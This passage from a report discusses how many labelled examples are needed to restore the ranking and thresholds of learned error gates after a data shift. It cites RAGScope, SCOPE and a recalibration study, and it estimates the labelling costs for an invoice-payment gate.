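*RAGScope* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how many labels it takes to restore a gate's risk ranking. The gate predicts whether an answer is unsupported by the retrieved documents. On 14,900 examples from six sources, its AUROC was 0.879 when the training data included all six. When the gate was trained on five sources and tested on the sixth, its AUROC averaged 0.466, slightly worse than chance. On one source it was 0.218, so the gate mostly ranked supported answers as riskier than unsupported ones.

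They then trained the gate only on labels from the new source:

| Labels from the new source | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 0 (trained on the other sources) | 0.466 |
| 0 (share of the answer's words missing from the documents) | 0.644 |
| 25 | 0.639 |
| 50 | 0.665 |
| 100 | 0.675 |
| 200 | 0.685 |

With 50 labels, the gate ranked answers better than a simple word count that needed no training, but its advantage was small even with 200. The gate didn't get back to 0.879, though that figure pools all six sources and may partly reflect differences between them. Liu and colleagues conclude that 50 to 200 labels restore a useful ranking, and they recommend keeping a learned gate switched off in a new setting until labelled cases show that it ranks in the right direction.

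These numbers probably understate what a gate for actions needs. Unsupported answers were fairly common in the data, but only about one invoice in 100 would result in a wrong payment, so the firm would have to label about 5,000 random invoices to find 50 wrong payments. It could find 50 among only 160 stopped payments, but the gate already catches those errors.

Resetting a threshold for a loose error budget can also take a few hundred labels. *SCOPE* (2026) calibrates language models that judge which of two answers is better, and lets them abstain when unsure. With a 10% error budget, the average risk stayed within budget even with 50 labels, but the judges abstained more than they did with larger sets. In one case, a judge decided 25.9% of comparisons with 50 labels, 37.5% with 200 and 43.4% with 1,000.

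Repeated recalibration can work when labels are available. Rahman and colleagues made their scores gradually noisier over nine stages. Violations rose from 1.7% to 5.7% under a frozen threshold, while recalibrating the threshold at every stage kept them between 0.1% and 0.5%. They took the labels from recorded runs, but a firm would have to collect its own.

Showing that the error rate is low takes the most data. As calculated earlier, a 0.2% budget at 90% confidence requires about 1,150 cases without an accepted error. After a shift, the firm has to collect that many new cases under the new conditions. At $4 a review, this costs about $4,600 each time, and another shift may come before the firm has finished.
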